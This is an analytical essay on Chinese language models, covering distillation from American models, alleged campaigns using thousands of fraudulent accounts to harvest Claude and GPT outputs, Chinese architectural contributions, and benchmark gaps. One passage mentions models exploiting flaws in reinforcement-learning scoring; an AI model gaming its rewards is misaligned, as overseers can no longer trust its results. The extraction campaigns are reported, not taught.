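In the original form of distillation, from 2015, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities that a "teacher" gives for the next token. If the teacher gives "car" 60% and "truck" 30%, the student learns that both words fit the sentence, and how well. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the American researcher Nathan Lambert, points out that companies selling access to closed models don't expose enough information for this. A Chinese lab that uses GPT or Claude has to train on the text of the answers instead. The two methods reduce different errors:

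learning from probabilities: error = −Σ p(v) · log q(v)

learning from text: error = −log q(w)

p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, the sum runs over all possible tokens, and w is the token the teacher picked. The second error, averaged over many samples from the teacher, equals the first. A lab can therefore train a student to much the same result from text alone, but it needs more text than it would with the teacher's probabilities.

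Labs mostly use text from a teacher model after the main pretraining and before reinforcement learning, to give the student model its first examples of a skill. The teacher can also write practice tasks, grade the student's answers or clean up existing data. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as graders on a large scale, because it would cost too much for a small gain.

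The reinforcement learning that follows has to use the student's own attempts. Generating them takes most of the compute at this stage, and a lab can't buy them from a competitor. Distilled examples help mainly at the start, since a model that fails every attempt at a problem has no success to learn from. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that a lab can manage without distilled examples by having the model try each problem many times, training it on the correct answers and repeating the process. Millidge works at Zyphra, an American AI company that also distils. He thinks a teacher's answers don't solve the harder problems, which are building varied practice tasks and stopping models from exploiting flaws in the scoring.

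### What the student keeps

The clearest public experiment is DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen and Llama models, which used 800,000 samples and no reinforcement learning. The table gives the Qwen results from *DeepSeek-R1*, with two models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
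| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
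| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Distillation worked very well for a model of moderate size. The distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat the version trained by reinforcement learning alone by more than 25 points on the AIME, although DeepSeek had trained that version for more than 10,000 steps. Distillation also took little data. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contain around 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

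Small models trained on R1's outputs fell well short of R1, by an amount that depended on the test. The smallest Qwen model achieved 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but only 47% on science and 26% on programming. It easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse on the other two tests, so the mathematics scores alone would greatly overstate what it had learned.

Epoch AI found the same problem when it tried to convert such results into compute. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of hundreds or more when judged by MATH, but only by a factor of several when judged by GPQA. Two other cases gave rough estimates for broader ability. Olmo 3, an American open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size using a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were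 distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the small models do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold with little loss of general ability, though it calls this conclusion weak. It doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and some labs face a shortage at least that large. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

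### The allegations

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security, an American site on security policy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, said it traced the activity using technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought mainly outputs on programming and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek sought reasoning, graded answers and acceptable replies to politically sensitive questions.

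Anthropic's evidence seems strongest for MiniMax, which it caught before MiniMax released the model in question. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of that traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 640,000 a day.

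The White House described deliberate campaigns "to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" in an April memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), which regards distillation as a serious security threat. On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core" of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement.

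The table combines Anthropic's counts with the agencies' claims, as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | American models used, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude, GPT-5 |
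| MiniMax | over 13 million | Claude |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Claude, including Fable 5; GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none published | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 |
| StepFun | none published | not named in these reports |

The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. Their advisory may not independently confirm Anthropic's claims, since Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation.

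In October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compiled the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges to four firms. SCSP warns that the figures are the provider's allegations, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods.

### What the Chinese side says

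China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In an earlier reply about Moonshot's Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory.

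A blanket denial is hard to believe, because Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for the investigation published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Three of the papers give a good idea of the scale:

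- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents on programming problems.

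These papers are better evidence than the allegations in one respect, since anyone can read them. But they describe fairly small projects and don't establish how much the leading Chinese models gained from distillation. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work. Reuters found that government documents encouraged distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper for industry, but didn't tell companies to use American models.

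In its account of R1, DeepSeek wrote that it did not deliberately add synthetic data when pretraining V3's base model, but that some of the web pages in the training data contained answers from OpenAI models. It said it created R1's first reasoning examples by taking answers from R1-Zero, keeping the correct and readable ones, and having human annotators and V3 rewrite them.

The agencies claim instead that DeepSeek used American models to generate synthetic data for R1. The public evidence can't settle this. But R1-Zero nearly matched R1 on the AIME without any worked examples. If DeepSeek described that experiment accurately, R1's mathematical ability did not depend on copied reasoning. American data could still have improved R1's writing or its behaviour as an assistant.

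The agencies also complained that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. That is a fair criticism of how people used the figure, but it doesn't change the number of chip-hours.

### Is it the main driver?

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and thought distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

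The volumes are large enough to matter for some labs. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The comparable dataset for Olmo 3, a model he helped build, has only 20 billion. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But training on a stronger model's text sometimes makes a model worse, so labs need to do research to benefit from it.

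Lambert regards DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion that DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into Qwen. A few billion tokens can therefore greatly improve a model that has not learned to reason. But by the time of Anthropic's report, DeepSeek had its own reasoning model and could generate such data itself, so Lambert is probably right that these exchanges added little. Anthropic may not have detected all of DeepSeek's exchanges, however, and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models more than Anthropic's.

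Timing is a serious problem for the official's view. Alibaba accounted for almost two-thirds of the exchanges Anthropic counted, all in the spring of 2026, and the agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024. SCSP's report includes rough readings from an index of more than 50 tests, which put the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the period in which the gap narrowed therefore came before the campaigns, and the gap widened while they were under way. But Chinese labs could have distilled American models earlier without anyone counting it, and the gap might have widened more without distillation. SCSP itself says that the convergence does not show what caused it.

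Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Axios reports in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the White House accused Moonshot in July of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation. The agencies later repeated the charge. But scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. That is too little time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, though Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers near the end of training. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3.

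He also judged in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation from closed American models made at most a relatively small contribution. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot says changes to its model design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2.

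Lambert and Millidge both think that distillation is no longer a main driver of Chinese labs' progress, if it ever was one. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to, so imitation accounts for less. Millidge expects that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese labs much, because China has plenty of experts who could write worked solutions. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies that have their own data.

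Both sides have a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter export controls, which it defends partly by arguing that Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. Lambert and Millidge have both built models with synthetic data and would not want governments to restrict it. But DeepSeek's published experiments support their technical argument. Distillation probably matters most when a lab enters a field where it has no good data yet. It also helps labs that have money but can't buy enough chips, because paying for another company's outputs lets them use that company's compute.

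### American labs do it too

Anthropic says frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI's mini models are an example. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. The following month, Caixin Global reports, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, and publicly described its use of distillation.

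Some American developers also learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began the model's later training with text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. The dispute is more about permission than technique, because Moonshot publishes its weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

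American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor for worked solutions by human experts, which Millidge calls distilling from people. He says Chinese labs get similar material from American models because it is cheaper. If he is right, much of the benefit to them is saving money on data they could have bought elsewhere.

### Would Google's or Meta's models have served as well?

Google's models probably would have worked as teachers for most purposes, and in some cases they already did. The agencies name Gemini among DeepSeek's sources, and Google's security team has reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that could mean DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give it. Early research on reasoning models also used Gemini's visible chains of thought before Google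 hid them.

A slightly weaker model is not necessarily a worse teacher. Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning datasets have struggled to benefit from the strongest models, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. Meta's open models have another advantage: a developer who has the weights can see all the model's output probabilities and train on them, which is the original form of distillation.

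OpenAI's models would have been harder to replace in 2023 and 2024. The teacher models in all three of Reuters' examples were OpenAI's, as were the models whose answers DeepSeek found in its web data. Without access to them, Chinese labs would have had to wait for a model from Google or pay people to write more examples.

Losing Claude would have mattered most for agents that write software. Anthropic's counts for Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly concern this kind of work, and in February 2026 Lambert thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at it. He expected that advantage to shrink within months, but in July he still ranked Anthropic first among labs and OpenAI second. He placed Meta sixth and Google seventh, behind both Moonshot and Zhipu, though Google's place partly reflected delays to its larger model. The best Chinese labs could have learned little about programming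 from Meta or Google at that point, unless those two had moved faster in a world without Anthropic and OpenAI.

This is probably Anthropic's most direct contribution to Chinese AI. Several Chinese labs seem to have obtained many examples for one commercially important skill from its models.

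## What have Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and others added of their own?

Several Chinese companies besides DeepSeek have done original work. Rotary position embedding, the Chinese invention most widely used in language models, came from a much less famous company in 2021. Moonshot has since made an American training method work at large scale and built an unusual model around its own form of attention. Alibaba's inventions are less striking, but more developers build on its models than on any other company's. Baidu started earliest but has had the least influence since 2023.

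### Rotary embedding

A Transformer's comparison of a query with a key does not by itself account for word order. Google's original design added a set of numbers for each position to the token's numbers. Su Jianlin, then at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, instead encoded position by rotating the queries and keys.

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, begin with queries and keys of only two numbers each, which work like arrows on a flat page. The model turns the query at position m by an angle of m · θ and the key at position n by n · θ. Their match is then:

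score = |q| · |k| · cos(φ + (m − n) · θ)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the arrows, and φ is the angle between them before turning. The positions affect the score only through m − n, the distance between the tokens. If θ is 10 degrees, a query at position 7 turns by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 turns by 40, which changes the angle between them by 30 degrees. The change is the same at positions 107 and 104, so turning the arrows affects the scores within a phrase the same way wherever the phrase occurs.

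Real queries and keys are longer, so the model splits them into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at its own speed. With 128 numbers and the speeds Su chose, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

Su first described the method in Chinese blog posts. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* tested it and explained it in English a few months later, with the stated aim of bringing it to wider attention. In models with about 1.4 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.173 with rotary embedding, 2.223 with a method from Google's T5 model and 2.240 with GPT-3's method. The rotary model also learned about 30% faster than the one with GPT-3's method, and the rotations added only 1% to 3% to the computing time.

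In *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026) call rotary position embedding a core component of Transformers for language, images and 3D. Su took the Transformer and the formula for the rotation speeds from Google, but the central idea was new. It also owed little to OpenAI. Su and colleagues compared their model with Google's BERT, and the method didn't require a model as large as GPT-3.

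### How Moonshot scaled up Muon

By early 2025 Su was at Moonshot, where he helped adapt an optimiser, the rule a developer uses to adjust a model's parameters during training. Most large models used AdamW, which sets the change to each parameter from that parameter's own history. The American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators published an alternative, Muon, in 2024. It treats a layer's weights as one matrix, W:

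M = μ · M(previous) + G

O = M with all its singular values moved close to 1

W(new) = W − η · O

G is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight. M is a running total of gradients, and μ and η are fixed settings. An ordinary update mostly changes the matrix in a few dominant directions. Evening out the singular values makes the network learn in the other directions too.

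Calculating singular values exactly would be slow, so Muon uses five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round turns a singular value x into:

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is accurate enough for training.

Muon had worked well on small models, but Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that its advantage shrank in longer training runs with larger models. One cause was that some weights kept growing, beyond the range that 16-bit numbers can represent precisely. Another was that the size of an update depended on the shape of the matrix. If the longer side is 4,096, the typical change to a weight is 1/64 of η, and if it is 1,024, the change is twice as large. Moonshot fixed both problems in the last line:

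W(new) = W − η · (0.2 · √(longer side) · O + λ · W)

The term with λ shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as AdamW does. The square root keeps the matrix's shape from affecting the size of the changes, and the 0.2 makes them about as large as AdamW's. A developer can therefore switch from AdamW to Muon without searching for new settings. Moonshot also wrote software to run Muon across many chips.

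Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needed about 52% as much compute as AdamW for the same result, and used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. They acknowledged that others were working on both fixes at the same time. The saving may also be smaller than they estimated. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned several optimisers more carefully and found that the advantage of methods like Muon fell from 1.4 times for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

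At Kimi K2's scale of a trillion parameters, the Muon optimizer let some attention scores grow out of control. Moonshot's solution, MuonClip, shrinks the query and key weights of any attention head whose scores pass a limit.

NVIDIA then brought Muon back to the United States by adding support for it to Megatron, its software for training large models, and used K2 as one of its test cases. The chips spent about 2% less of their time on K2 itself with Muon than with AdamW, a small loss if Muon reduces the training needed by even a tenth. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW on two NVIDIA-style models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, with the largest gains in programming and common-sense reasoning.

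### What is inside Kimi K3

According to the technical report on K3, the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Its parts have a mixed ancestry:

| Part | What it does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 layers | Keeps a memory of fixed size instead of a growing cache | Moonshot, extending an American design |
| Latent attention, in 24 layers | Looks back over the whole text | DeepSeek |
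| Gate on the latent attention | Lets the model turn down a head's output | Similar to a gate that Alibaba studied |
| Attention Residuals | Let a layer choose which earlier layers to draw on | Moonshot |
| LatentMoE | Compresses each token before sending it to the experts | Nvidia |

Kimi Delta Attention is the most important. Ordinary attention stores something for every earlier token, whereas this design keeps one table of numbers, S, and updates it as each token arrives with its key k and value v:

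fade: S′ = D · S

read: r = the value that S′ now returns for k

correct: S(new) = S′ + β · k · (v − r)ᵀ

The model first lets old information fade. It then looks up the value the table already holds for the new key and writes in only the difference between that and the new value, scaled by β. New information therefore replaces outdated information under the same key instead of being added to it.

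*Kimi Linear*, Moonshot's earlier report on the method, describes it as an extension of Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at Nvidia and MIT developed. Gated DeltaNet fades each head's whole table at one rate. In Moonshot's version, D holds a separate rate for each row, so the model can forget some things quickly and keep others longer.

A fixed-size table can't hold everything in a long text, so K3 keeps ordinary attention in about a quarter of its layers. Only those layers need a cache that grows with the text. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti and Rieder, 2026) compared five designs at 350 million parameters and found that Moonshot's design, trained with Muon, had the lowest error. The test was independent, but the models were tiny compared with K3.

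Attention Residuals change how layers connect. In a standard residual network, each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. K3's layers calculate how useful each earlier output is and weight it accordingly. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this adds about 4% to the cost of training and improves results slightly but consistently. Swiss researchers had tried weighted sums of earlier layers in 2024, but their weights did not depend on the text.

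Moonshot's K3 does not use rotary embedding. Its delta layers process tokens in order, so they carry information about position. Raschka knows of no other model near the frontier that omits explicit position encoding in every layer, so Moonshot took a risk here rather than copying a safe design.

The value of these ideas is harder to judge. Moonshot says that, along with better data and training, they gave K3 a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2. But Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, notes that the company has not disclosed K3's chips, chip-hours or number of training tokens. Outsiders therefore can't check the figure.

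### Do other Chinese labs build on DeepSeek's designs?

Moonshot's Kimi K2 closely resembles DeepSeek-V3, including its latent attention. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) explains one of the main changes. K2 has 64 attention heads instead of V3's 128. Doubling the number would have reduced the error by only 0.5% to 1.2% but increased computation by 83% on a text of 128,000 tokens, so the gain did not justify the extra computation for agents that work through long files.

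Moonshot moved closer to DeepSeek again in November 2026. In K3.1 Pro it replaced the 24 layers of latent attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention, in which an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's delta attention with DeepSeek's latent attention, sparse attention and wider residual connections, according to Raschka's notes.

DeepSeek also borrows from the other labs. Its V4 uses the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had scaled up, and a type of residual connection that began at ByteDance. In January 2025 MiniMax released a 456-billion-parameter model that used a fixed-size memory in seven of every eight layers, but it returned to ordinary attention that autumn. Alibaba's main models have never adopted DeepSeek's latent attention. DeepSeek is the most influential of these labs, and Interconnects reports that its rivals respect its research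 taste above anyone else's, but they are not all making versions of its models.

### Qwen as a base for other people's work

Alibaba's first Qwen model followed Llama closely, and the early progress of the Qwen models came mostly from data. Alibaba began changing the models' architecture more substantially in 2025.

| Release | Date | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2023 | Llama-like design, up to 3 trillion training tokens |
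| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | Up to 18 trillion tokens, many sizes |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | About 36 trillion tokens; one model can answer at once or reason first |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | The same mixed design in the main series |
| Qwen3.8-Max | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion parameters |

Alibaba also saw the promise of the American design. Its Qwen3-Next came out some weeks before *Kimi Linear* and had the same three-to-one mix of layers. Alibaba's clearest research contribution is the gate on attention. Its researchers compared more than 30 variants and got the best results from a simple one that multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, depending on the current token. This gate made training more stable and improved results on long texts. The paper won a best-paper award in 2025 at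 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

Qwen matters more as a starting point for other developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives (models adapted from an existing one) rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Qwen's rise began in earnest with Qwen2.5. Llama's share peaked at 44% and fell to 11%. By March 2026, Qwen had nearly 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Llama.

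Those downloads overstate Qwen's importance at the frontier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads in the report, and automated software fetches small models repeatedly. Six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads in February 2026 as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Researchers' reliance on Qwen has also caused problems. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a team led from the University of Washington trained a Qwen mathematics model using reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Llama and the American model Olmo did not improve in the same way. Many papers had tested new training methods only on Qwen, so some of their gains may have come from abilities Qwen already had.

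### Why Baidu fell behind

Baidu announced Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, before any other large Chinese company had shown a rival to ChatGPT. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, played recorded demonstrations at the launch, and the company's shares fell by as much as 10% that day. The public could use the chatbot from the end of August, after the regulator approved it. In October, Li introduced ERNIE 4.0 and said it was in no way inferior to GPT-4.

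The next major version, ERNIE 4.5, came out 17 months later. In that time Alibaba released three generations of Qwen, and DeepSeek released V2, V3 and R1. In February 2025 Baidu added DeepSeek's R1 to its search engine, which is hard to reconcile with Li's confidence in his company's models.

Baidu had also kept its models closed, and it charged a monthly fee for the best one. Then Li told investors in February 2025 that DeepSeek had taught him how much open release helps adoption. Baidu made Ernie Bot free in March, when it launched ERNIE 4.5, and published the weights of ten versions of that model in June. The largest has 424 billion parameters and uses Baidu's own design, with separate groups of experts for text and images and a group that both share. ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu unveiled that November, has 2.4 trillion parameters.

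Baidu probably lost outside developers by keeping its models closed, and the Chinese labs that publish their weights told Lambert they value such developers' feedback. But this can't fully explain Baidu's decline, because ByteDance also keeps its main Doubao models closed and is the company other Chinese labs fear most. The long gap between Baidu's major versions seems more important. Baidu had money, early scaling research and a head start in chatbots, so its decline is evidence against the idea that starting first gave a Chinese company a lasting advantage.

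### Video generation

Chinese companies have at times led the world in generating video. OpenAI set the direction by showing its Sora model in February 2024, but did not release it to the public until December. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, opened its Kling model to users in June. Both models use a Transformer that gradually turns random noise into a clip, a design that academics in the United States had published in 2022.

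Kuaishou followed OpenAI's demonstration but beat OpenAI to market. In June 2025, ByteDance's Seedance ranked first in Artificial Analysis's comparisons, where people choose between clips without knowing which model made them. Google and others have also ranked first, so no country has a settled lead.

In 2026, Gul recounts, a realistic clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, made with a later version of Seedance, went viral. Major studios threatened to sue, and ByteDance paused the model's worldwide launch. ByteDance and Kuaishou run huge video platforms, which probably gives them better training material than most American labs have, although neither has published what it used.

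### American products with Chinese models inside

Chinese open models passed American ones in quality in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3. Lambert and Brand base this on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, and find much the same on Artificial Analysis's index. Cumulative downloads of Chinese models did not pass those of American models until late July 2025. By March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models.

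The comparison leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it shows only who gives away the best models. Lambert also campaigns for more American investment in open models, and these figures help his case. But separate data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, support them. The Chinese share of open-model use there rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months.

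Some of that use is inside American products. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. The company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, and said that about three-quarters of the compute had gone into its own further training. According to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (*Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了*, 2026), the American start-up Cognition offered K3 in its programming agent Devin as soon as the weights came out. Cognition called it the first open model in its tests to come close to the frontier.

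These companies chose Chinese weights much as Chinese start-ups chose Llama in 2023. The weights are attractive partly because they are cheap and partly because there is no comparable American model to download.

### Does Chinese research culture favour following?

After visiting Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba's Qwen team, Meituan, Xiaomi and several other labs in 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that Chinese companies are "set up as the perfect fast-followers". He argues that a good model now comes from many small improvements to data, design and training, and that researchers sometimes have to drop their own ideas for the good of the model. He thinks Chinese researchers accept this more readily, while Americans have more reason to promote their own work. Many of the core contributors he met were students, who had few fixed ideas about what should work and could pick up new approaches quickly.

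He says these habits suit problems that someone else has already shown to be solvable, but may suit open-ended research less well. Some lab leaders told him they wanted a more ambitious culture, but others doubted it would come soon, because schools and incentives would have to change first.

A commenter who claimed to work at one of the labs disputed parts of this, writing that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. The commenter agreed that China's engineering culture helps labs execute quickly but doubted that it would be enough to build superintelligence, which they said also takes wider thinking about science, society and morality. They added that, in practice, a pure engineering mindset and power tend to crowd out such thinking.

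The reply disagrees with Lambert's admiration more than his argument. Both writers agree that the labs are good at following, and Liang and Yao Shunyu had made similar complaints about Chinese caution. But Lambert's evidence is a short series of conversations with his hosts, and he had suspected the answer before he went. A chip shortage would produce much of the same behaviour, and everyone he met wanted more Nvidia hardware. National culture also doesn't explain why Moonshot took risks with K3 while other labs kept to safer designs.

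Lambert also noticed that the developers he met were devoted to Claude and used it to write their software, even though Anthropic does not sell it in China. This dependence is separate from copying, and it means Anthropic may be speeding up Chinese research simply by making a good tool. The effect could be shrinking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip software towards the end of the project.

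### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Chinese labs could also depend on the United States for people. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, traced the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. Of the 201 they found information on, more than half (111) had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter (49) had spent time at an American institution. Most of those 49 had gone back to China.

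Liang told Yu in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. The Hoover figures suggest that he exaggerated, or that DeepSeek's wider group of authors was more mixed, but they support his main point that the company could find most of its talent at home. They are less informative about Moonshot, whose founder did his doctorate in the United States. They also cover where people studied, not what they read, and a researcher who never left Hangzhou could still have learned the field largely from American papers.

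## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

By the broadest available measure, the best Chinese model of July 2026 was four to five months behind the best American ones. Other results range from a gap of about 3% to a hacking test on which the Chinese score was less than half the American one. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The cause of the lag is less clear, since either imitation or a shortage of chips could produce one of this length.

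### Measuring the gap in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one scale. It assumes that each model has a general level of ability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a · (C − D)))

The number *a* measures how sharply scores on the test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all these values together, so a model doesn't have to take every test. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

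The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026. The shorter lag runs from the first American model that scored at least as high as the Chinese one, and the longer lag runs from the last American record-holder that the Chinese model beat.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | American models just below and above | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (above) | about 14 |
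| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day, not just for release dates. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

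A difference in scores can also be converted into months. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring American model when K3 came out, had 162.48 points, and K3 had 157.33. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year:

(162.48 − 157.33) / 14 × 12 = 4.4 months

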